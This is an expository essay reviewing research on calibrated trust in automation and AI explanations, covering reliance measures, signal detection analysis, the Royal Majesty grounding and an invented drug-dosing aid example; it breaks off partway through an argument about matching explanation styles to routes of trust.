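# How Different Kinds of Explanation Affect Calibrated Trust in Automated Systems

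## Trust, reliance and three ways to explain a recommendation

Calibrated trust in automation is trust that matches what an automated system can actually do. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, took up the subject because operators of autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers made two opposite errors, following equipment that had failed and refusing equipment that worked. People who take advice from artificial intelligence (AI) can make both errors too. Designers commonly try to prevent them by explaining the grounds for an output, hoping that users will then accept the good outputs and reject the bad ones. Some explanations read like a message from a friendly colleague, some use the vocabulary of a profession, and others lay out a rule and its inputs. These may not all affect trust in the same way, and more trust may not always be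 an improvement.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, gives one of the most cited definitions of trust in this field. It defines automation as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Trust is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does: switching the system on, leaving it on, or accepting its output.

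Because this definition requires the user to be vulnerable, trust is involved only when something bad can happen to them. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that an experiment that only asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust.

Lee and See separate attitude from behaviour with a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step, so an operator may trust a controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

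People can also rely on a system they don't trust. *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) describes Linda Winthrop, a data analyst at a large bank who depended on a central computer system for most of her information but had little or no trust in it. Her data sometimes disappeared. Even when the system ran smoothly, she doubted that it was doing the right calculations, so she kept parallel records and reworked most of the figures by hand. As a result, a report took her almost twice as long as it should have. A log of system use would have shown her as a regular user despite the distrust she would have reported on a questionnaire.

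Reported trust and reliance can also differ with AI. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people report trusting an AI system but do not use it. It also cites newer, more limited evidence of the reverse, including a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but revised their judgements about equally after advice from either. An explanation could therefore raise trust ratings without changing behaviour, or vice versa.

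Some philosophers argue that a person can rely on an AI system, as on a chair, but cannot trust it, because genuine trust requires a trustee with good will or a sense of commitment. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat such systems as things they can trust, whether or not they are right to. In one study, for example, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Lee and See's definition can be used without settling this dispute, since it describes the user's attitude and requires no good will in the machine.

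### When trust fits the system

Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's capability. For example, a driver has calibrated trust in a car's lane-keeping when they trust it about as much as its performance merits. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, as when the driver reads a book while the car handles bends it often misjudges. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capability, as when the driver grips the wheel on a straight motorway where the system has never failed.

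Resolution is a separate property that describes how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If a driver trusts an excellent lane-keeping system only slightly more than a poor one, their trust has low resolution. It may still happen to be well calibrated for some middling system.

Specificity concerns what the trust attaches to. With high functional specificity, the driver trusts the speed control but not the lane-keeping when only the speed control deserves trust. With high temporal specificity, trust in the lane-keeping falls when snow covers the road markings and recovers when the road clears. In a process-control experiment, operators' distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another, which suggested that functional specificity is hard to achieve (Muir and Moray, *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process control simulation*, 1996).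 The result needs some caution because FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in a register of replications, lists a 2021 attempt to repeat the study as failed.

These terms describe the attitude. For the behaviour, researchers use two terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, often caused by false alarms. Overtrust may lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse, but neither always does.

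The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a well-documented case of misuse. The ship was due to leave Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the navigation error to the GPS receiver's antenna cable, which came loose about 52 minutes into the voyage. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, computing the ship's position from heading and speed alone, and the autopilot stopped correcting for wind, current and sea. At about 22:25 the next evening, the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket with 1,509 people on board, some 17 miles from where the officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB says the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours. Lee and See give 24 hours, which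 is hard to reconcile with the times of departure and grounding.

The officers checked their position by plotting it on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver, so the chart always matched the screen. They also relied on an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning. Once both positions were calculated from the same heading and speed data, they matched and the alarm did not sound. Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system on board, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and regular comparison with it would have exposed the error.

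Nobody made that comparison, and the NTSB suggests that after three and a half years of reliable GPS the officers may have thought a second source unnecessary. If so, their trust matched the long-run record quite well but lacked temporal specificity, because it did not change when the equipment's condition changed. Trust was only part of the cause. The NTSB lists overreliance alongside inadequate training, deficient design and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course.

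Lee and See's example of disuse is the paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers, whom Zuboff studied for her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*. Burton-Jones's essay on the book, *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, collects her evidence on how workers responded to computerized plants. Zuboff wrote of operators' "blunt mistrust of the electronic data", and one worker asked, "What does that number actually mean?" Other workers came to rely so completely on the computer that they could not recognize a real problem on the floor unless it appeared on their screens, according to *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book.

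Disuse does not always come from doubts about accuracy, though. Zuboff's 1981 paper also describes a bank that installed a system to do routine credit calculations. Six months later, none of its twenty analysts had used it. They felt it encroached on their "brain" work, and one asked why the system should do the thinking. A better explanation of the system's calculations would probably not have changed that analyst's mind.

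### What trust rests on, and what warrants it

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three bases. Performance is the automation's current and past operation, including its reliability. Process is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation and the user's goals. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. The three correspond roughly to the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in one another.

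People also use one basis for trust to draw conclusions about another. A long run of good results suggests a sound mechanism, and knowing the mechanism lets a user predict where results will be poor. Lee and See argue that trust tends to be robust when it has several bases and can be fragile when it has only one. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had plenty of information about performance and little about process. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise industry's trade body, the NTSB noted that the officers did not know the receiver could switch to dead reckoning. An explanation of a single output is usually meant to supply this kind of process information when the user needs it.

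Trust is a state of the user, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, and either can exist without the other. Jacovi and colleagues tie trustworthiness to a "contract", a stated function that the user expects the system to fulfil. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. On this account, it makes little sense to ask whether someone trusts an AI model without saying what they trust it to do.

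They then argue that trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it. The test is whether the trust would change if the system's capability did. Suppose a user trusts a model because its interface looks polished. Polish and accuracy may well go together, since a large budget pays for both. But if someone secretly made the model's predictions worse and left the interface alone, the user would trust it just as much, so the trust was unwarranted all along. Even if the model happens to be excellent, the trust is unwarranted, and the user avoids being let down only by luck.

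Jacovi and colleagues note that some writers call warranted trust "calibrated". However, trust is calibrated whenever its level matches the system's trustworthiness, even by luck, whereas warrant depends on where the trust came from. Researchers can test for warrant by measuring trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

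According to Jacovi and colleagues, an explanation can help produce warranted trust only if the user understands the model's true reasoning and that reasoning matches what the user already regards as good reasoning for the task. A layperson who reads a clear decision rule in a specialist field meets the first condition but may have no way to meet the second.

### One recommendation, three explanations

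An invented case illustrates these distinctions. A hospital uses a dosing aid, a program that reads patients' records and recommends drug doses. For one patient, it recommends half the usual dose of a drug that the kidneys clear from the blood, because the patient's estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of kidney function, is recorded as 28. In a healthy young adult, the eGFR is roughly 90 or more. The aid has correctly applied its rule, which is to halve the dose when the eGFR is below 30. But the 28 comes from a blood sample taken the previous week, when the patient was badly dehydrated. This morning's sample gave 61, and that result has not yet reached the aid. The right dose is the full one, so a clinician who accepts the recommendation will undertreat the patient.

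The aid might present its recommendation in any of these forms:

| Version | Text on the screen | Shows the value 28? | Shows the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm personal message | "I've looked carefully at your patient's situation, and I'd feel much happier if we halved the dose today. I know how much you want to keep her safe." | No | No |
| Clinical shorthand | "eGFR 28, ↓ renal clearance. Rec 50% dose." | Yes | No |
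| Rule with inputs and conclusion | "Rule: if eGFR is below 30, give half the usual dose. Input: eGFR = 28. Conclusion: give half the usual dose." | Yes | Yes |

Lee and See describe people coming to trust through feeling, resemblance to something familiar, and analysis, and each version relies on one of these routes. All three versions give the same recommendation, with the same fault. In Jacovi's terms, the aid is trustworthy with respect to the contract "apply the dosing rule correctly" but, today, not with respect to the contract "use current laboratory values". The rule version is a faithful explanation because it correctly describes how the aid reached its output, even though that output is wrong.

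A clinician who has seen this morning's result of 61 can catch the error from the shorthand or the rule, because both show a number that conflicts with it. The warm message gives them nothing to compare with it. None of the versions shows the date of the sample, so a clinician who has not seen the new result gets no warning. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had a similar problem. When the receiver lost its satellite data, the central console switched to dead-reckoned positions with no visible change. The only signs were a one-second alarm and some very small letters on the receiver, which was in the chart room behind the console.

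Suppose that an experimenter shows the warm message to one group of clinicians and the rule to another, and that the second group catches the error more often. The difference could come from the wording or from the eGFR value of 28, which only the second group saw, so the result would not show that displayed reasoning calibrates trust better than warmth does. Wording and content can be varied separately, since a warm message can include the value ("I'm a little worried about her kidneys. Her eGFR is 28, so I'd feel happier with half the dose") and a rule can omit it ("Rule: if kidney function is below the threshold, halve the dose. Kidney function is below the threshold. Conclusion: halve the dose"). To isolate the effect of warmth, the experimenter needs to compare messages with the same content.

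## How to measure whether trust is calibrated

An experimenter comparing two explanations with the same content may get one result by asking clinicians how much they trust the dosing aid and another by counting how often they follow it. Neither measure shows whether an explanation helped clinicians tell good recommendations from bad ones. To find out, the experimenter needs to know which recommendations were right and analyze responses to the right and wrong ones separately.

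### What questionnaires and behaviour measure

Trust is an attitude, and nobody can observe an attitude directly, so psychologists usually measure it by asking people to rate a set of statements, called a scale, and then adding up or averaging the ratings. For trust in automation, researchers often use the 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000.

Researchers can measure reliance from people's behaviour. They can count how often a person accepts a system's output or, when the task is to estimate a number, calculate the weight of advice. This is the distance the person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. For example, someone who values a house at £200,000, sees an AI estimate of £300,000 and settles on £250,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

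*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) argues that research on explainable AI (XAI) often confuses measures of attitude with measures of behaviour, which may be one reason its findings on transparency and trust conflict. It compares two experiments from 2019 that both set out to measure trust. Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and found that heatmaps and example-based explanations increased trust, which they defined as the percentage of cases in which people relied on the machine's prediction. Cheng and colleagues showed people the inner workings of a university admissions algorithm. This improved participants' understanding of the algorithm but did not change their trust, as measured by a survey scale. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Lai and Tan measured behaviour and Cheng and colleagues measured an attitude.

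People's confidence in their own ability and the risks of the task also affect reliance, so trust ratings and behaviour can differ even within one experiment. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. A researcher might have wrongly inferred differences in use from the ratings alone, or equal trust from the usage data alone.

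*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's self-reported reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Self-reported reliance was more weakly correlated with use of the AI's explanations, at 0.26, and people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less. This could be because doubts led them to check the evidence, or because checking it gave them doubts.

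Another problem with using questionnaires to measure calibration is that their scores are hard to compare directly with a system's trustworthiness, as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) points out. If users give an average rating of 5 out of 7 to a system that is right 80% of the time, it isn't obvious whether 5 is too high or too low. Acceptance rates are easier to compare with a system's accuracy, but people may accept an output for reasons other than trust, such as wanting to finish sooner.

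### Why a correlation with trust is not enough

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies, selected from 1,305 search results for 2017 to 2024. They found that trust tends to be somewhat higher when explainability is higher. The pooled correlation is 0.196 in their results table and 0.194 in their discussion. They call it moderate in some places and weak in others. "Weak" fits better, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

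Results also vary across the studies. Atf and Lewis report an I² of about 78%, meaning that roughly that share of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. By their estimate of the spread, the true correlation in a given setting could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular kind of explanation, especially as the studies range from simple models that people can read directly to charts and written accounts of complex ones. It also mostly reflects what people say about their trust, since sixty of the studies used surveys or questionnaires. The other thirty used methods such as interviews and observation.

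Even a strong correlation between explainability and trust would not show that explanations calibrate trust, because calibration also depends on how capable the system is. Suppose users trust an excellent aid too little and a poor aid too much, and adding explanations raises trust in both by the same amount. The two would be positively correlated for each aid, but trust would become better calibrated for the excellent aid and worse calibrated for the poor one.

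A good explanation should sometimes reduce trust. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, distinguish between using explanations to help people recognize correct predictions and using them to help people recognize false ones. If an explanation shows that a recommendation was based on an eGFR of 28, a clinician who remembers that this morning's result was 61 should trust the recommendation less. If an experiment used only faulty recommendations, the most useful explanations might produce the lowest trust ratings.

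### Acceptance of right and wrong outputs

Some behavioural measures share a weakness with trust ratings in that they ignore whether the AI's advice was right. The agreement fraction is how often a person's final decision matches the advice, and the switch fraction is how often they change their first decision after seeing it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, of which eight reported the agreement fraction and eight reported the switch fraction.

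*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows with an example why the overall acceptance rate is not enough to measure calibration. An aid advises on ten decisions, each with two options, and is right about seven. A user who accepts all its recommendations gets seven decisions right, and one who rejects them all gets three. A user who accepts seven recommendations gets all ten decisions right if those seven are the correct ones, but only four if they include all three wrong ones.

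Researchers separately count how often users accept wrong outputs (over-reliance) and how often they reject correct ones (under-reliance). Reporting only one of these can mislead, because a user who rejects every output shows no over-reliance. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 experiments reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance, so at least five reported over-reliance without under-reliance.

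False trust, a measure from research on explanations written by language models, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It depends on the system's accuracy as well as the user's judgement. A user who accepts 75% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones has a false-trust rate of about 14% with a system that is right 80% of the time, and 40% with one that is right half the time.

### Whether the advice changed the decision

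A user whose decision matches the advice may have reached it without the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking participants to decide, showing them the advice, and then asking them to decide again. They count only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ and one of them is right:

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
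|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

They use these outcomes to calculate two rates:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first decision and right advice in which the person switches to the advice.
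- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first decision and wrong advice in which the person keeps their own decision.

In the dosing case, a clinician who has seen this morning's result correctly chooses the full dose, and the aid then recommends half. Keeping the full dose is correct self-reliance, while switching to half is incorrect AI reliance. A colleague who has seen only last week's result might choose half the dose before consulting the aid. A simple count of accepted wrong outputs would include this as over-reliance, although the aid only confirmed a mistake he had already made. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out.

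Reporting both rates lets readers tell whether an explanation improves people's judgement or only persuades them. Suppose an explanation raises relative AI reliance from 60% to 80% but lowers relative self-reliance from 70% to 50%. People now change their minds more often both when they should and when they shouldn't. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same two rates to examine how bias in an AI system affects each kind of reliance.

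Asking people to decide before they see the advice has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many people outside the laboratory see the advice at the same time as the task and never make a separate first decision. Making one may also anchor people to it. The rates also exclude every case in which the person and the AI agree at the start, which may leave few cases to analyse. Even so, 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis asked for a decision before showing the advice.

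### Sensitivity and criterion

If an explanation makes people accept more right outputs and also more wrong ones, they may have become better at telling right from wrong outputs, or just more willing to accept outputs in general. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse decisions under uncertainty, measures these changes separately.

The theory assumes that each output gives the user some impression of how likely it is to be right. Right outputs produce stronger impressions on average, but some wrong outputs look better than some right ones. The user accepts any output whose impression is above a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, measures discrimination as the distance between the average impressions from right and wrong outputs. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. It is zero when the threshold is midway between the two averages and negative when the user leans towards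 accepting.

If both sets of impressions follow normal distributions with the same spread, researchers can calculate both measures from the two acceptance rates:

- d′ = z(acceptance of right outputs) − z(acceptance of wrong outputs)
- c = −½ × [z(acceptance of right outputs) + z(acceptance of wrong outputs)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(75%) is about 0.67 and z(90%) is about 1.28.

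Suppose users accept 75% of an aid's right outputs and 50% of its wrong ones. Their sensitivity is 0.67 − 0, or 0.67. After the designers add an explanation, users accept 90% of right outputs and 73% of wrong ones. Sensitivity is still about 0.67 (1.28 − 0.61), but the criterion has fallen from −0.34 to −0.95. This is an acceptance shift, because users accept more outputs but are no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

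The effect of this shift on accuracy depends on how often the aid is right. Suppose every decision has two options, so a user who rejects a wrong output gets the right answer. If the aid is right 80% of the time, users without the explanation are right in 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70% of cases, and users with it are right in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 27% = 77.4%. If the aid is right only half the time, the same change in behaviour lowers users' accuracy from 62.5% to 58.5%. The table compares this explanation with an imaginary one that does improve discrimination.

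| Measure | No explanation | Explanation that shifts acceptance | Explanation that improves discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 75% | 90% | 85% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 50% | 73% | 35% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.42 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.34 | −0.95 | −0.33 |
| Joint accuracy, aid right 80% of the time | 70% | 77.4% | 81% |
| Joint accuracy, aid right 50% of the time | 62.5% | 58.5% | 75% |
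| False trust, aid right 80% of the time | 14% | 17% | 9% |
| False trust, aid right 50% of the time | 40% | 45% | 29% |

Higher joint accuracy does not always mean better discrimination. An experimenter who tested only the 80% aid and reported only accuracy would credit the first explanation with a gain of more than seven points, even though it would come entirely from users accepting advice more often from an aid that is usually right. With these acceptance rates, the explanation raises accuracy when the aid is right more than about 60% of the time and lowers it otherwise.

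Even with the 80% aid, users who saw this explanation scored below the 80% they would have reached by accepting all the aid's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues use the term complementarity for cases where a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. Users who saw the second explanation narrowly achieved complementarity with the better aid, but those who saw the first did not.

An acceptance shift is sometimes an improvement. People who discriminate this poorly should accept nearly everything from an aid that is right 80% of the time, so an explanation that moves them in that direction helps them. But they should be much more selective with the 50% aid. If an explanation makes them equally lenient with both aids, they have not learned from it which one deserves more trust.

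The finding that discrimination did not change also depends partly on the measure used. After the explanation, the gap between the two acceptance rates shrank from 25 to 17 percentage points, which looks like worse discrimination. But the ratio of the odds of accepting a right output to the odds of accepting a wrong one rose from 3 to about 3.3, which looks slightly better. The two measures are based on different assumptions about how acceptance rates move when people become more lenient, so a small change in discrimination is more convincing if it appears on more than one measure.

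*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar pattern. The AI's advice drew on more than one kind of data, and participants saw it either as a single recommendation or broken down by source. Adding plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for the single recommendation and by 3.8 points for the breakdown. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of explanations on acceptance also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against treating the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The experiment found no sign of such an improvement, though it could have missed a small one.

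### What trust studies vary and what their scales measure

Measuring discrimination requires a system that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. To measure whether a person's overall trust fits a system, researchers usually also need to change the system's capability, as in the test for warranted trust. Mehrotra and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, say that without such a change researchers cannot show that an intervention calibrated trust correctly.

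Few studies of trust calibration compare users' trust with what the system can do. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) searched for research on calibrating trust, found more than 1,000 papers and kept 96 that made this comparison. They excluded any study that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because its results could not show whether an increase in trust was appropriate. They also removed duplicates, unreviewed work and papers without quantitative data from human participants, so not every excluded paper had ignored capability. Only two of the 96 papers were about medicine. Many other health papers had tried to increase trust regardless of how well the system performed.

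Most of the 96 studies varied the system's capability, typically by changing its reliability. In one experiment, different groups used systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Researchers most often checked whether people gave the more reliable systems higher trust ratings. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that this test is only relative. People might rate a 90% system above a 60% system and still trust both too much. In Lee and See's terms, the test is closer to a measure of resolution than of calibration.

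Some researchers instead work out the best behaviour and measure how far people depart from it. Jensen and colleagues asked participants to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images, either by checking each image or by passing it to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate how many images a participant should delegate for a given reliability of the aid. In one condition, delegating 18 images counted as overtrust and delegating 10 as too little trust. This gives an absolute standard for behaviour but not for trust, since a participant who delegated 18 images may just have wanted less work.

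Measuring both attitudes and behaviour would help with these problems, but this is not standard practice in every part of the field. Of the papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, about 40% used only self-reports to judge whether trust was appropriate, about 26% used only behaviour, and about 20% used both. The rest were theoretical papers without user studies.

It is also unclear how many things a trust scale measures. Many scales include separate questions on Lee and See's three bases of trust (performance, process and purpose), but Wischnewski and colleagues found that few researchers analyse the answers separately. Two papers that did, one on users' emotions and one on repairing trust after errors, suggest that the same intervention can affect the three bases differently. Explaining how a system reasons, for example, might make its process seem sounder without changing what people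 think of its performance, and a single total score could hide the difference.

It is also unsettled whether distrust is just a low level of trust. If it is, a researcher can reverse the scores for statements such as "I am wary of this system" and add them to the scores for statements such as "I am confident in this system". But a clinician who relies on the dosing aid and checks every laboratory value might agree strongly with both. Her total would then fall near the middle, as would the total of a colleague with no opinion. Visser and colleagues favour treating trust and distrust as separate dimensions, partly because a person can pursue the benefits of a relationship while watching for its risks. They cite several studies that support the separation, but acknowledge that empirical tests are still scarce and that researchers have studied distrust much less than trust.

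## How feeling, resemblance and understanding produce trust

Two clinicians can give the dosing aid the same trust score for different reasons. One has worked through its rule and found it sound, while the other likes the friendly tone of its messages. A change in the rule might alter the first clinician's trust but not the second's. Lee and See attribute such differences to three ways people turn information into trust, which they call analytic, analogical and affective. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of publication patterns, reports that a quarter of the articles in its main dataset cite their paper.

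### The three routes

On the analytic route, a person reasons about whether trust is worthwhile. Some organizational theorists treat trust as an expected-value calculation in which people estimate the probability of each outcome from experience. Suppose a clinician knows that the aid is right nine times in ten. Accepting a right recommendation unchecked saves her 10 minutes, and accepting a wrong one leads to two hours of corrective work. Counting only her time, accepting recommendations unchecked gains her an average of 9 minutes (0.9 × 10) and loses her 12 (0.1 × 120) per recommendation, so she should check them even though most are right.

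Analytic trust can also take the form of an argument from evidence. The clinician might reason that the rule is medically sound, that the aid applies it correctly and that the laboratory value is current, so the dose is right. If she learns that the value is a week old, she knows which part of the argument has failed.

Lee and See think these approaches are better at describing how much people ought to trust than how trust develops. People have limited time and attention, and even expert decision makers seldom consciously compare all their options. Lee and See liken the analytic route to what the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen called knowledge-based behaviour, in which people use a mental model of how a system works to make and evaluate plans.

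The analogical route takes less effort. A person places the agent in a familiar category and gives it the trust that category normally receives. For example, people trust an engineer they have never met because they know that engineers must have a certain education and are regulated. The category may come from the person's own observations, from a role or standard, or from what others say. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect, restoring trust that the alarm's actual reliability did not justify.

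A label can be enough to change how people categorize a source. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments, describes a study in which people found the same argument less persuasive when it was attributed to an "AI expert" than to a human expert.

People can also categorise a system by its manners. Lee and See discuss computer etiquette, the behaviour people consider acceptable for a machine in a given role. If a system has the manners of a competent assistant, users may infer that it will perform like one. Their expectations will be false if it resembles a competent assistant only in its manners.

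Lee and See compare the analogical route to Rasmussen's rule-based behaviour, in which people follow rules that pair a condition with an action, such as "if this alarm sounds, close that valve". These rules work well in the situations they were made for. Trust that depends on them can collapse when conditions become abnormal, because the usual assurances no longer hold.

The affective route is a person's emotional response when an agent meets or breaks their expectations, even ones they have never put into words. Lee and See quote a plant operator whom Zuboff interviewed, who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire and felt uncomfortable when computerization took him away from those signs. A breach of etiquette can also produce unease and reduce trust.

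On this account, emotions draw attention to a change in the situation and guide behaviour when no rule applies and there is no time to reason. Lee and See do not pair the affective route with any of Rasmussen's three types of behaviour. They leave how the third type, skill-based behaviour, relates to the routes as a question for research.

### Why Lee and See give feeling the largest role

In Lee and See's model, analysis and analogy both contribute to feeling, but feeling influences them more than they influence it. Lee and See describe trust as ultimately an affective response. This is partly true by definition, because the framework they adopt treats any attitude as an affective evaluation of beliefs. But the claim that feelings change people's reasoning more than the reverse needs evidence.

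The model also includes feedback, in which existing trust affects what information people look for and how they interpret it. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that participants who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less (correlation −0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." This fits the model, but a considered judgement that the AI was unreliable could also have led people to check it.

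Lee and See support the central role of feeling with two lines of brain research. One concerns patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain. These patients could still reason and remember, but their emotions and decisions were impaired. In a gambling task, they pursued immediate rewards and did much worse than healthy participants. After a large loss, healthy participants had a strong skin-conductance response, a sign of emotion, while the patients had no comparable response. The healthy participants later began to show this response before risky choices and to avoid those choices, even though they had not yet explicitly recognized the risk. The neurologist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis explains this by proposing that bodily reactions to past outcomes influence later decisions in similar situations.

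The other line of research used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Rilling and colleagues (2002) found activity in two brain areas, the orbital frontal cortex and the anteroventral striatum, after cooperative outcomes. When people played a computer that responded cooperatively, only the orbital frontal cortex, of these two areas, was active.

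These findings do not establish that feeling dominates analysis in trust. The patients show that people need emotion to decide well in some tasks, but not that emotion outweighs reasoning when both are intact. The gambling task also had no automated adviser. The game did have a computer partner, and the missing striatal response suggests that part of the emotional reaction to human cooperation may not carry over to machines. The game does not show whether it carries over to software that converses like a person. Lee and See say only that emotional reactions "may be" a critical element of trust.

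The gambling task also differs from a friendly explanation in where the feelings come from. The healthy participants' feelings came from wins and losses, so those feelings were a useful guide to which choices were bad. A kind message can make a clinician feel comfortable before she has any evidence about whether the recommendation is right.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites several studies in which a failure of automation reduced trust much more than a success increased it. This difference does not show whether people used the affective route. It could be an emotional reaction to a broken expectation, but a person who calmly estimated the system's success rate could react in the same way. After nine successes in ten attempts, the observed rate is 90%. One more success raises it to 91% (10 out of 11), while a failure lowers it to 82% (9 out of 11).

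Lee and See also report that a small fault with unpredictable results can damage trust more than a large but constant error. Surprise may explain this, but operators can also learn to correct for a constant error, so they have an analytic reason to mind it less.

### Other ways to divide trust

In 1995, the management scholar Daniel McAllister proposed a simpler scheme for trust between colleagues. Cognitive trust comes from evidence that a colleague is competent and dependable, and affective trust comes from an emotional bond. Lee and See's analytic and analogical routes would both lead to cognitive trust, so the scheme does not distinguish a clinician who has checked the aid's rule from one who trusts the aid because it sounds like a specialist.

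Researchers have used a similar division for AI. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) measured "competent" and "emotional" trust in 407 people who had talked to a chatbot about a fictional flood-protection budget. The two scores shared 60% of their variance, so people who rated one kind of trust highly tended to rate the other highly too. However, only competent trust predicted whether people followed the chatbot's case against the budget that experts had recommended. This is some reason to distinguish the two, although participants rated their trust after deciding, so their decisions may have affected the ratings.

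In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) build on Lee and See but use two processes. People may examine information carefully (systematic processing) or apply a rule of thumb to a cue (heuristic processing). A cue is any information in the system that can contribute to a judgement of trust. For instance, a certificate from a regulator may trigger the rule "trust the authorities". People are more likely to use heuristics when they lack the ability or motivation to examine the information, so the process depends on the user as well as the cue. A rule of thumb can still give good results if experience supports it.

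*Rhetorical XAI* (Liu, Su and Lease, 2025) applies Aristotle's three means of persuasion to explanations of AI: appeals to reasoning (logos), to the credibility of the source (ethos) and to emotion (pathos). These are close to Lee and See's three routes, but Liu and colleagues use them to examine how an explanation can show why an AI system is worth using, as well as how it works. An explanation could persuade people of this and still leave them trusting the system too much.

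The schemes correspond only roughly:

| Scheme | Understanding | Resemblance | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and See | Analytic | Analogical | Affective |
| McAllister | Cognitive | Cognitive | Affective |
| Liao and Sundar | Systematic | Heuristic | Mostly heuristic |
| Liu and colleagues | Logos | Ethos | Pathos |

*Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) describes Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model as an extension of Lee and See's work. The model divides trust according to whether differences in it come from the person, the environment or the automation. It can help explain why two people respond differently to the same explanation, whether each person's trust comes from feeling, resemblance or understanding.

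### The argument for matching explanations to routes

The three-route model suggests that designers could calibrate trust by choosing explanations to suit each route. The argument has three premises:

1. People form trust by an affective, an analogical and an analytic route.
2. Social cues mainly feed the affective route, domain language the analogical route, and reasoning explanations the analytic route.
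3. Information that arrives by a suitable route makes trust track the system's capability.

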